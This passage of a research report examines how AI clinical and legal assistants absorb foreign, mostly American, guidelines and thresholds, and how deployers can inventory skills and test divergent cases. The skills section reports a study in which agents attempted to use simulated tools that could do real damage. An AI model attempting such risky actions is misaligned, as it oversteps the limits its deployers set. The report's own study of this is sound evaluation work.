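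Readers can't tell from the partners' names whose rules prevail when the partners disagree. GINA's *The Global Initiative for Asthma and OpenEvidence Partner to Deliver Asthma Strategy* (2026) says that the platform can combine GINA's recommendations with articles from NEJM, *JAMA* and other journals, but gives no order of precedence. Nobes and colleagues refer to a hierarchy that gives weight to guidelines, systematic reviews and large clinical trials. This hierarchy ranks kinds of evidence, so an American guideline and a Kenyan one would rank equally. Nobes and colleagues also ask how far licensing deals determine which evidence appears in the answers.

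Paragi found no independent technical audit, no published figures on the quality of the search, and no public account of how the company splits documents into passages. Outsiders can't easily check these things, because the tool requires professional credentials. The librarian behind UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* could not log in without a medical licence. Clinicians with access can follow an answer's citations to see which organization wrote the rule, but the citations don't show which other rules the system left out. US source-disclosure rules may give a hospital more information.

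According to GINA, OpenEvidence answers physicians in their own language. This makes the origin of a norm harder to notice. A doctor in Dakar who reads an American guideline in English has at least one reminder that it comes from elsewhere, but loses that reminder when the answer is in fluent French.

Nobes and colleagues record that OpenEvidence withdrew access in the European Union and the United Kingdom on 27 April 2026, so the hospital in Lille can no longer use the tool. In the notice on its website, which *OpenEvidence: qué es, por qué ha desaparecido en Europa* (2026) reprints, the company blames "mounting regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems" in both places. It names the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act "among other rules" but does not identify the others. The Act does not apply in the UK as it does in the EU, and Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated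 in the UK and EU* suggests that the company also left Britain because British guidance had so far followed similar lines. The stated reason does not concern American content, so the withdrawal is not evidence that European regulators objected to imported norms.

### Agent skills

OpenEvidence also lets clinicians write reusable instructions that change how it responds. Paragi describes these "Dotflows", launched in April 2026, and a marketplace for exchanging them. They resemble the skills that programming agents load. Guidelines describe what people should do, and a model may or may not repeat them. Because skills are instructions for the agent itself, their norms can take effect even if they never appear in an answer.

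*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, divides the know-how in a skill into three parts. Operational procedures are the steps of the task. Decision heuristics are rules of thumb for choosing between options. Normative constraints are the conditions under which the work counts as acceptable, such as required tests, limits on access and records the agent must keep.

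An inventory of skills that covered only the normative constraints would miss the value judgments in heuristics. Zhou and colleagues describe heuristics as settling what to try first, what evidence is sufficient and which trade-offs to prefer. A skill for handling customer complaints might instruct the system to offer a refund before investigating, or to investigate first. Either order could appear as an ordinary step in the procedure, with no "must" or "should" to alert a reviewer.

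Reviewers also need to open a skill's whole folder. To save space, an agent typically sees only the skill's name and a short description until it decides to use the skill, then loads the full instructions. Someone who approves a skill from its description alone has not seen those instructions. Zhou and colleagues recommend that a specification state what the skill can do, where it applies, its preconditions and its constraints, and give examples and counterexamples. That covers part of a scope label, but not who set the rules or when.

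In ordinary skills, rules are often scattered through paragraphs of advice. *Contractual Skills* (Liu, 2026) proposes a template that makes them easier to find by giving them separate fields. Its 14 fields include permissions, constraints, evidence, and "human gates", the points at which the agent must wait for a person's approval. In a sales skill, for example, the rule that the agent may not promise a price or a delivery date would appear in a fixed place.

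Liu tested the idea on three business skills with eight models, and other models scored the 960 outputs. All eight models scored higher with a contractual skill than with no skill, by 0.12 to 0.44 points, and most scores lay between 4.5 and 5. Liu also compared the contractual skills with plain skills that contained similar information without the fields. The contractual version scored slightly higher on six models and slightly lower on two, and the largest gap was 0.08 points, so most of the benefit came from writing the rules down rather than from the fields.

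In a second test, Liu rewrote eight public skills in the contractual format, and the rate of critical errors fell from 8.3% to 1.3%. The test had no plain version with the same added information, so it can't separate the effect of the fields from that of the extra content. The tasks were also synthetic, and no human expert scored the results.

In a third test, agents worked with simulated tools, some of which could have done damage in a real company. Together, the eight models tried to use the risky tools 42 times without a skill, 4 times with a minimal skill, 8 times with the plain one and 6 times with the contractual one. Claude Opus 4.7 made more attempts with the contractual skill (four) than with none (two). Liu concludes that software still has to block forbidden actions, and that the fields mainly help people review a skill. That is already useful for an inventory, because the fields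 show reviewers where to look. None of the 14 fields is reserved for a rule's issuer, jurisdiction or date, so a deployer would have to add those.

Reading skills one at a time still misses problems that arise between them. Kang installed two skills for recording expenses that differed mainly in their wording. In 8 of 16 matched pairs of requests, the agent chose a different skill when the user asked to "log one personal purchase" rather than "record one personal expense". If one skill required receipts for expenses above €25 and the other for those above €75, the user's choice of words could decide which limit applied.

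Ordinary testing would probably not reveal overlaps between skills. When Kang gave two skills overlapping responsibilities, the wrong one handled only 3 of 32 everyday tasks, although the small model reported nearly every overlap when asked directly. In another test, when Kang replaced the yes-or-no conditions for using each skill with vague descriptions, conflicts over which skill to use rose from 3 of 32 tasks to 30, while the share of tasks done correctly dropped by about three percentage points. Overlaps are likely in practice, since a study that Liu cites found redundancy among 40,285 publicly listed skills. An audit should therefore compare skills that do similar jobs and record which one takes precedence.

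### Norms that no sentence states

An inventory built from sentences can list only the norms that somebody wrote down. If a reference work describes CT in detail and never mentions MRI, it steers clinicians towards CT without ranking the two, so there is no sentence to extract. Staff can find some of these omissions by searching the knowledge base for anything on the same point as each local rule, then listing the rules for which the search finds nothing. In Lille, this would show whether the vendor had left out the HAS guide.

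A knowledge base's categories also carry norms. A risk calculator developed in the United States may require the patient's race, which French hospitals generally do not record. Staff can't complete the form without sorting patients by race, even though no sentence in it recommends doing so. Reviewers can look for such cases by entering a few real local records and noting which fields they can't fill in and which patients fit none of the options.

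The hardest gaps to find are in data that nobody collected. When published literature can't answer a question, OpenEvidence consults a repository of more than 10 million observational studies, which Atropos Health generated from health records and insurance claims. Paragi reports Atropos's own analysis of about 3,000 complex questions from physicians, in which a search of published papers answered about 44% and the repository gave usable answers to another 50.1%. Patients whose care left no health record or insurance claim can't appear in these studies. A hospital in a country where many people pay for treatment in cash would have to compare the patients in the studies with its own, because the text of an answer wouldn't show who was missing.

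## Testing the system on cases where the rules disagree

An inventory shows where the knowledge base and the local rules conflict, but not which of them the system follows. To find out, a deployer needs divergent cases, which are test cases where the two sets of rules give different answers.

### Writing and scoring the cases

Every row marked "conflicts" in the inventory can supply at least one test case. Where the rules set different thresholds, the case has to fall between them. The French wine shop should test its assistant with a 19-year-old customer, because both sets of rules allow a sale to a 30-year-old and forbid one to a 15-year-old. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a medical case of this kind, in which a 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. The US edition of BMJ Best Practice recommends a statin for people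 her age with diabetes, whatever their risk. The International edition, which here follows NICE, recommends one routinely only when the risk reaches 10%.

The two rules must also concern the same decision. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) requires paired recommendations to share the same condition, patient population, stage of disease and decision point, and rejects pairs that merely overlap. For example, the French time limit for thrombolysis runs from the first symptoms, while the American one runs from when the patient was last seen well. These times differ for someone who woke up with symptoms. They are the same for a patient who collapsed in front of witnesses 12 hours ago, so that patient makes a usable case if the description includes the scan results on which treatment depends.

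Accidental clues about the country can spoil a test case. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) turned 100 Reddit posts about legal problems into short scenarios and removed words that pointed to one place, such as "DMV", the usual American name for the office that issues driving licences.

The deployer then runs each case with three different prompts. The first names no rule, so the answer shows the model's default. The second names the local rule ("Answer using the HAS guide") and tests whether the model can apply it without seeing the text. The third includes the local document and tests whether the model can find the rule and follow it. A model that fails the second test but passes the third probably hasn't learned the guideline. A model that fails the third has some other problem, which better search will not solve.

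Scorers should work from a key written beforehand, without knowing which model or condition produced each answer. They need at least four labels: follows the local rule, follows the outside rule, presents both or asks which applies, and follows neither. They should also ignore which guideline an answer claims to follow, because that claim may be wrong. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), no model gave the right guideline title more than 60% of the time for any country, region or international body.

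### Thirty conflicts in neuroradiology

The fullest test of this kind comes from Lille itself. Bazerbachi and colleagues searched cases at the university hospital for situations where an American society and a non-American one had published conflicting advice. The advice could conflict on whether to scan, which scan to use, when to do it or how to set it up. They wrote 30 fictitious vignettes, drawing on guidelines from 18 societies in the United States, France, Britain, Canada and Europe. They gave the vignettes to GPT-o3 (from an American developer), Mistral Large (French) and DeepSeek R1 (Chinese).

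The first two rows below count the answers that agreed with the American guideline. The other rows count the answers that correctly followed the guideline named in the prompt. Each count is out of 30.

| Condition | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-o3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline named, English | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| No guideline named, French | 25 | 26 | 24 |
| American guideline named | 26 | 23 | 24 |
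| Non-American guideline named | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Non-American guideline named, web search on | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| Non-American guideline named and attached | 26 | 27 | 24 |

A second run a day later gave consistent results. Bazerbachi and colleagues attribute the American default mainly to the dominance of American text in the training data. Asking the questions in French changed little, but this was a weak test of the effect of language because the rival guideline was sometimes British or Canadian, and there is no reason a question in French would lead a model to British advice.

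Models gave the right answer only 30% to 37% of the time when the user named a non-American guideline. Naming the American one didn't improve accuracy over naming none. The name seems to identify which guideline the user wants without providing its recommendations. Web search raised accuracy on the non-American guidelines to 50% to 80%, and attaching the document raised it to 80% to 90%.

The paper's abstract overstates this last result, reporting that the full text restored accuracy to "above 90% across all models". The results section gives 95.0% for GPT-o3, 90.0% for DeepSeek and 86.7% for Mistral, and those figures include the American guidelines. On the non-American guidelines alone, no model exceeded 90%. The paper suggests that the remaining errors come from poor handling of PDF files or difficulty finding the relevant passage in a long document.

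The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The researchers ran the basic tests through the developers' programming interfaces but used the public websites for web search and attachments, so some of the gain may come from differences between the two versions of each product. The two neuroradiologists who scored the answers agreed on 93% of their ratings, but they had also selected the cases, and the paper does not mention hiding from them which model or condition produced each answer.

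A fourth model, MedGemma 1.5, is a small medical model that Google released in January 2026. Its answers matched the American guideline in 19 cases, the other guideline in none, and neither in 11. "Neither" has to be a separate label because leaving out those 11 cases would make the model appear to follow the American guideline every time. When the prompt named a non-American guideline, the model got 1 of 30 right. Medical training did not remove the lean toward the American guideline, though a model this small may have been too weak for the task.

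### Newer models

The three main models date from 2024 and 2025. The regional test by Bergamaschi and colleagues, from November 2026, is the closest to a repeat on newer models. For that test, a language model compared the US and International editions of BMJ Best Practice on 82 topics and turned the differences into 731 pairs of patient cases. Seven Gemini models, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered each case once for each region, with the region named in the prompt.

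On average, the models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the US versions. Web search added 4.2 points to the International scores and slightly lowered the US ones. Supplying the matching edition raised the averages to 82.4% for the US and 77.0% for International, which implies starting points of about 69% and 58%. Every model scored lower with the wrong region's edition than with no document.

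The gap is much smaller than in the neuroradiology study, where naming a non-American guideline instead of an American one lowered scores by 40 to 57 points. Newer models may have improved, but the two tests are too different to measure progress, since this one named a region and the neuroradiology study named a specific guideline. The International edition also draws partly on American guidelines, so its rules may be more familiar to the models than those of a French radiology society.

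The study relied on Gemini models to write the cases, answer them and grade the answers. No clinician wrote or audited the individual cases, and the researchers checked the grader against physicians on a different set of questions. They did not test Google's larger models or any other company's models. The results are good evidence that some late-2026 models still have an American lean, but a hospital using a different model would have to test that model for it.

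On the International cases in this study, models sometimes used local terms, such as NHS pathways or the British emergency number 999, while still applying criteria more typical of American practice. A grader reading quickly could mistake such an answer for one that follows British practice.

### Low scores with other causes

Many studies compare a model's answers with one country's guidelines. A low score shows that the model departs from those guidelines, but not that it follows someone else's.

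Gieser, Pudasaini and Müller (2025), in *Comparing German medical guidelines with recommendations by large language models*, tested ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity on haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a rare disease that damages the kidneys. They derived 24 questions from the German guideline and added 10 from real patients. ChatGPT agreed fully or almost fully with the guideline on 24 of the 34 questions (70.59%), and Perplexity on 23 (67.65%). The study didn't compare the answers with another guideline, so the remaining answers could reflect foreign practice, outdated advice or mistakes. A German hospital could conclude that these versions needed checking, but not that their answers were based on American rules.

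How much a comparison between countries can show depends on how the researchers judge each country's answers. *Dr. LLM Will See You Now* (Zeng, Steinke and colleagues, 2025) put 54 cases on bowel cancer screening and follow-up to ChatGPT-4.5 from Canada, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom. The answers were fully correct in 50.0% of cases for Canada, 63.0% for Italy, 40.7% for Romania and 55.6% for the UK. Asking in Italian or Romanian made almost no difference.

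Italy scored higher than Canada, even though the researchers judged Canadian answers against "North American guidelines", which an American default ought to have helped the tool meet. Italy and Romania had no national guidelines that covered every case, so surgeons there judged the answers by accepted practice, and their standards may have been looser or stricter. Romania had the fewest fully correct answers, but the surgeons rated all the rest partially correct rather than incorrect. The researchers also did not select cases on which the four countries disagree. Their figures support checking the tool in each country but don't show where its errors come from.

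A study of antibiotic prescribing gives a clearer picture because it scored several parts of each decision separately. In *GP or ChatGPT?*, Nguyen, Amin and colleagues (2025) gave 24 vignettes, half of which called for an antibiotic, to six models and to four general practitioners, one each from Ireland, the UK, the United States and Norway. They compared the answers with each country's national guidelines. The paper's text and tables disagree in places, and the figures here come from the tables.

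In the Norwegian cases, the models were right about whether to prescribe 92% to 96% of the time. They chose the right antibiotic 50% to 67% of the time and gave the right dose and duration 0% to 17% of the time. None cited the right Norwegian guideline more than 13% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, gave the right dose and duration in 92% of British cases and 8% of Norwegian ones.

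Countries mostly agree on which infections need an antibiotic, so a model can get that decision right without drawing on Norwegian guidelines. Doses and durations vary more, and accuracy on them fell sharply. A deployer that tested only the decision to prescribe would have concluded that the models worked well in Norway. The study did not check whether the wrong doses were the ones recommended in the United States, and all six models it tested are now old. The dose scores also seem to rest on only the 12 vignettes that called for treatment. Doctors found dosing hard too, with the four general practitioners scoring between 50% and 75% against their own national guidelines.

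### Which country's law

A study of legal questions provides a better-designed test of where a default comes from. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, on matters such as unemployment insurance and protection from discrimination. They gave each prompt to seven American and Chinese models in English and Chinese, under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator, who did not know which model had written each answer, labelled all 2,520 answers by the country whose rules they assumed. A second person relabelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83.3%.

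When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of answers to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts. All seven models showed this pattern, regardless of where their developers were based. Without that instruction, the models assumed one country's rules less often. American models with no added instructions assumed US rules in 29.2% of their English answers, and most of their other answers compared several countries or stayed general. An organization that tells its assistant to be brief and decisive could therefore get more answers that assume the wrong country's rules without saying so.

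Language mattered far more here than in the neuroradiology study. Chinese is closely associated with one country's institutions, whereas French wording pointed to the rival guideline only when that guideline was French. A deployer whose staff or clients write in several languages should test all of them. The tests should also cover people who write in one country's language but live under another's rules, such as a Chinese speaker in Germany.

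These prompts had no single correct answer because they didn't name a country. Curran and colleagues named the place in theirs, and had lawyers check whether the models described the relevant law accurately. Across three models from late 2024, the error rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney, and the rate of major errors was 24%, 37% and 46%. Every answer that cited the tenancy act of New South Wales, Sydney's state, contained an error. These results suggest gaps in the models' knowledge of smaller jurisdictions, but they don't show that the models were applying Californian law in Sydney, which would need a different fix.

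Newer models do well when a question names the jurisdiction and offers a choice of answers. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presented neutral scenarios, such as a 16-year-old buying an online membership, and asked for the outcome under Chinese, Californian or German law. GPT-5.6 answered 99.6% correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 98.3%. When the models instead had to match several conclusions to the three jurisdictions, GPT-5.6 got the whole set right in 43.7% of cases and Claude in 86.9%. A model can evidently recognise each jurisdiction's rule and still confuse the rules when it has to consider several at once, which is the situation a mixed knowledge base creates.

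The near-perfect scores probably overstate the models' ability. Yang and colleagues rejected or reworked questions on which three checking models disagreed, which would have removed some of the hardest. Multiple choice also shows the model the right rule among the options, whereas a clinician or tenant who types a question gives it none.

### How many cases are enough

A small test leaves a wide margin of error. The neuroradiology study used the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fit an observed one:

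$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed share, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 27 out of 30, the interval runs from 74% to 97%. A hospital with that result can conclude that its system usually follows the American rule on conflicts like these, because even the lower end is far above half. But it can't tell whether the system follows that rule three times in four or nearly always. For 90 out of 100, the interval is 83% to 94%, so the hospital could rule out three in four.

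A perfect score leaves some doubt too. If a repaired system follows the local rule in all 30 cases, the interval still runs down to 89%, so the system might fail one time in ten. The hospital would need 73 cases without a failure to bring the lower end up to 95%, and few departments have that many genuine conflicts to test. For conflicts where a failure could kill someone, staff should read every failure and not rely on a percentage.

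Running the same 30 cases three times produces 90 answers, but they aren't independent, because a model that gets a case wrong once will tend to get it wrong again. Treating them as independent would give a 90% score a confidence interval of 82%–95%, which is too narrow. The repeats measure how stable the answers are, but finding out how far the result generalizes requires new cases.

A deployer comparing a system before and after a repair should look at which cases changed. DeepSeek's score on non-American guidelines rose from 9 to 15 when web search was on. Six answers could have improved with none getting worse, or eleven could have improved while five got worse. If web search had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely. Six out of six changes would then go in the same direction about 3% of the time, while a split at least as uneven as eleven to five would happen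 about 21% of the time. The second pattern would therefore be weak evidence of improvement, and the deployer would need to find out why five answers got worse.

These intervals don't correct for the choice of cases, and the 27 out of 30 result comes from questions chosen because guidelines conflict, not from a normal day's questions. If 5% of clinicians' questions involve a conflict and the system follows the outside rule in 90% of those, about 4.5% of all its answers go against the local rule.

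### How a test can mislead

A grader may share the norm that the test is supposed to detect. Wang and Suresh used human annotators because a language model might grade by its own assumptions about institutions. Bergamaschi and colleagues gave the grader a written key, which reduces this risk, but a grader can still accept a familiar foreign answer as an alternative. A deployer can check for this by mixing in some answers that correctly follow the outside rule. If the grader passes them, its other scores are unreliable. Human graders need the same check, particularly specialists who trained abroad or learned from American textbooks.

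Public benchmarks can hide the problem because they follow another country's standards. The main benchmark of Bergamaschi and colleagues contains 3,200 cases derived from US editions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.1% on it without help, but that score is weak evidence of how the model would do in Lille. The choice of benchmark can also change which repair looks worthwhile. Web search added an average of only 0.8 points on those 3,200 cases, compared with 4.2 on the International cases, so a hospital relying on the main benchmark might decide against using search.

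Averages across countries have a similar effect. The main ranking in *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, averages scores for Chinese and American law, so readers have to check the separate rankings to see how a model does on either. Locally written cases avoid this problem, and *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* used such cases from Kenya.

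Questions with the same answer under both sets of rules inflate the score. Suppose a French hospital tests its assistant on 100 ordinary questions, and the French and American answers are the same for 90 of them. An assistant that always followed American guidelines would score 90%, and the hospital might approve it. The 90 shared questions are still worth including as a check on general competence, but staff should report those results separately.

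A test that gives the model the right document doesn't measure whether the model can find it, and deployed systems often fail at that step. In one experiment by Bergamaschi and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to five documents from a catalogue of 354. Its choices included the right one for 97.3% of questions about treatment but only 56.1% of those about diagnosis, where the patient's condition was not yet known. Its answers matched the guidance 88.9% of the time when it had to find the document and 92.4% when the researchers supplied it. The catalogue contained only US editions, so the model never had to choose between editions from different countries.

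The hospital in Lille should therefore also run its cases through the live system and record what the search returns. If the assistant recommends MRI when given the French guide but CT in normal use, that record will show whether the search failed to return the guide or returned it alongside American passages that the model followed instead.

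## Working out what a borrowed threshold costs locally

A test may show that an assistant recommends treatment when the risk of disease reaches 10%, while the local rule sets the threshold at 20%. How much this difference matters depends on how many local patients have a risk between the two thresholds, and on how bad the deployer considers a missed case compared with a needless treatment.

### The judgment inside a threshold

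Suppose that treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit *B*, and that treating one who doesn't have it does harm *H*. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment gains *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* on average. That figure is above zero when:

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines *B* as how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it, and *H* as how much worse off a healthy patient is with the treatment than without it.

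Pauker and Kassirer brought this threshold into medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* Their later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of ordering a test first, which gives the doctor two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between.

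Anyone can also run the formula backwards to find the judgment behind a published threshold. A 10% threshold implies that *B* is nine times *H*, and a 20% threshold that it is four times *H*. Vickers and Elkin based a method of comparing diagnostic tools on this idea in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They took the risk at which a patient would accept treatment as evidence of how that patient weighs a missed case against a false alarm.

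The ratio varies widely between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with a suspicious spot on the lung. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very likely, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for the spot. Even a seemingly neutral cut-off of 50% implies that a missed case is exactly as bad as a needless treatment, which few doctors would accept for either disease.

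### Two hospitals, two right answers

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 600 have a 5% risk of a disease, 250 have a 15% risk and 150 have a 40% risk. A hospital with a 10% threshold treats the 400 people in the two higher-risk groups, while one with a 20% threshold treats only the 150 at highest risk. The table gives the average results, with *H* set at 1.

| Threshold | People treated | With the disease | Without it | Net gain if *B* = 4 | Net gain if *B* = 9 |
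|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 97.5 | 302.5 | 87.5 | 575 |
| 20% | 150 | 60 | 90 | 150 | 450 |

A hospital that values finding a case at four times the harm of a needless treatment does better with the 20% threshold, while one that values it at nine times that harm does better with 10%. If each borrowed the other's threshold, the first would lose 62.5 units and the second would lose 125, where one unit is the harm of one needless treatment.

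The whole difference comes from the 250 people with a 15% risk, because the two hospitals make the same decision about everyone else. The net benefit of treating one of them is 0.15*B* − 0.85*H*, which is −0.25 when *B* is 4 and +0.5 when *B* is 9. A deployer can therefore use its own records to estimate the net loss from a borrowed threshold, by adding up the gain or loss for each patient whose risk falls between the two thresholds. If very few patients fall in that range, the deployer can correct the mismatch later.

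Staff don't have to agree on an exact ratio either. In this example the two thresholds do equally well when *B* is about 5.7 times *H*, so if committee members' estimates range from seven to fifteen, they can adopt the 10% threshold.

Doctors may find it hard to put a number on *B*, but they can usually answer a more practical question. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) suggest asking how many men a urologist would biopsy to find one aggressive prostate cancer. An answer of ten means accepting nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, which is a 10% threshold. The urologist in their example gives about that answer, but can imagine colleagues acting at 6% or 7%. He would not biopsy anyone whose risk is below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and he thinks few patients would refuse a biopsy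 if their risk were above 20%. *B* is 19 times *H* at a 5% threshold and 4 times *H* at 20%, so reasonable people in one specialty can differ as much as two countries do.

The threshold can also determine whether a tool is worth using. In another example from Vickers and colleagues, 25 of 100 men have an aggressive cancer. A blood marker is positive in 72 of the 100, including 22 of the 25 with cancer. With a 10% threshold, biopsying all 100 men is slightly better than relying on the marker, because missing three cancers outweighs avoiding 25 unnecessary biopsies. With a 20% threshold, the marker is better. If a review in the knowledge base describes such a marker as useful, that judgment therefore depends on somebody's threshold, even if the review never mentions one.

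### Blood pressure on either side of the Atlantic

The 2025 American guideline defines high blood pressure as 130/80 mmHg or above. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline and NICE's guidance for Britain both set the threshold at 140/90 for clinic readings. A patient in Lille who measures 134/84 has high blood pressure only by the American definition.

In a 2018 paper in the *BMJ*, Khera and colleagues estimated that if China, where doctors then used 140/90, adopted the American threshold for hypertension, the number of people aged 45 to 75 with a diagnosis would rise by about 45%, to 55% of that age group. An assistant that applied the American definition to Chinese patients could tell tens of millions of people they have a disease their own doctors would not diagnose.

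This estimate measures the size of the band, not the harm to people in it. A diagnosis can worry people or raise their insurance premiums, but it can also get them to exercise. It doesn't always lead to a prescription. For people between the two thresholds, the American guideline recommends starting drugs straight away if their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 7.5%. The European guideline recommends drugs if that risk is at least 10% and three months of lifestyle changes have not lowered their blood pressure.

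The two guidelines use different risk calculators, which count different events (the American one includes heart failure), so the same patient can get a different risk estimate from each. The difference between their thresholds therefore doesn't show that the American guideline gives higher priority to preventing heart disease. To compare the two rules, a hospital should run its own patients' records through both and count how many people each would treat.

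### Databases that disagree about dangerous drug pairs

Hospitals rarely write their own rules on which drugs are dangerous together. They buy a database, and their prescribing software shows a warning when a doctor orders a listed pair. *Identifying Common Methods Used by Drug Interaction Experts for Finding Evidence* (Grizzle, Horn and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2017 study in which three commercial databases produced 25, 84 and 145 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions for the most serious categories of interaction. A hospital that writes 2,000 prescriptions a day would get 50 alerts with one product and 290 with another.

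The threshold formula gives a rough test of whether the extra alerts are worth having. If the hospital considers preventing one injury worth 199 needless interruptions, at least one in every 200 extra alerts has to prevent an injury. That rate may be hard to reach, because clinicians override more than 90% of drug alerts, and an alert can't prevent an injury if it is ignored.

*Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* (Hecker, Frahm and colleagues, 2022) compared three other databases on the medication lists of 627 patients at two German hospitals. Together, the databases listed 1,684 different interactions. Only 318 of these (18.9%) appeared in all three, and 55 had the same severity rating in all three.

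| Database | Interactions found | Rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Stockley's (British) | 706 | 264 (37.4%) |
| Drugs.com | 923 | 133 (14.4%) |
| MediQ (Swiss) | 1,161 | 10 (0.9%) |

MediQ found the most interactions but rated the fewest as severe. A hospital that interrupts doctors only for severe interactions would have warned about 264 drug pairs using Stockley's and 10 using MediQ. Hecker and colleagues found 110 pairs that Stockley's rated severe and MediQ rated mild. The severe interaction that affected the most patients, between aspirin and the blood thinner enoxaparin, was rated severe only by Drugs.com.

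Some of this disagreement reflects gaps in coverage rather than values, because Hecker and colleagues recorded "no interaction" for drug pairs that MediQ had not yet assessed. Editors may also have read different studies. The severity ratings look more like value judgments, because editors have to decide how bad and how likely an outcome must be before they call it severe. But a label such as "severe" doesn't give a probability, so a hospital can't use the formula to work out what the editors valued.

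These figures describe the products as they were in 2020, when Hecker and colleagues did their searches. Stockley's publisher updates it every month. A hospital choosing between databases today would learn more by running a recent month of its own prescriptions through each one, then having its pharmacists review the drug pairs on which the databases differ.

### Supplying risks instead of verdicts

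Sources could avoid much of this trouble by publishing risks and letting each user set the threshold. Some researchers already do something similar. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) studies when an AI system should depart from the usual order in offering a donated kidney to patients. Its evaluation covers seven ratios of how bad one possible mistake is relative to the other, from 0.1 to 9. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports what would happen to 1,000 heart patients at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%. A hospital can pick the threshold that comes closest to how it weighs the possible mistakes.

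Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether researchers can separate facts from values in this way. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

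The argument also applies outside laboratories. *Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Courts make the opposite trade-off, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

*Scientific Objectivity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises the best-known objection, which Richard Jeffrey raised in 1956. Jeffrey argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and let other people decide what to do about it. Rudner had anticipated this and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. That seems hasty, because someone can report an estimate without treating it as settled.

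Douglas gives a more persuasive reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which examines how researchers arrive at the probabilities in the first place. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who had given rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and examined their livers for tumours. Pathologists reclassified the liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the tumour count differed each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they took majority votes. Their count led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxin.

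A pathologist who classifies all the borderline growths as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous, which protects the public but may burden industry unnecessarily. Classifying them all as harmless has the opposite effect. Anyone who later uses the study to calculate a risk inherits that choice. Researchers also borrow thresholds, and Douglas notes that they usually take their standard of statistical significance from the tradition of their field or from their software package.

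In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen (2021) argues that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey. He also defends Isaac Levi's objection that decisions about how to act presuppose value judgments but decisions about what to believe do not. A treatment threshold is a decision about how to act, so it contains a value judgment even if Levi is right. Whether the risk figures also contain value judgments is still disputed. If Douglas is right, a hospital that imports only the probabilities still imports some of the judgments that went into them, though probably fewer than if it had imported the threshold as well.

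### Leaving the arithmetic to a model

A hospital that has a risk estimate and its own costs might put both in the prompt and let the language model choose. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on such decisions, with each model stating a probability and choosing an action. In one case, a student has failed every course so far, needless support would cost 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out would cost 1,000. Support is therefore worth offering once the risk of dropping out reaches 9.1%.

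When asked for a direct answer, every model made decisions that contradicted its own stated probability between a quarter and a half of the time. Step-by-step reasoning cut this to 5–8% for three of the models. Many of the stated probabilities also changed when the prompt mentioned costs, even though the evidence about the student was the same.

Yamin and colleagues then replaced one or both costs in half of the cases with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about how long the support takes to arrange. The models had to identify which costs, if any, were missing. When they answered directly, they were right only 11% to 43% of the time. This is worrying for borrowed thresholds because guidelines often give a threshold without the costs behind it. Extra training raised accuracy to at least 93% for five of the six models.

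The researchers did not test the largest models, which earlier studies had found to be fairly consistent. Even so, one line of ordinary software can divide *H* by *H* + *B* without such mistakes, so there is little reason to give the job to a language model of any size.

### Where the formula stops helping

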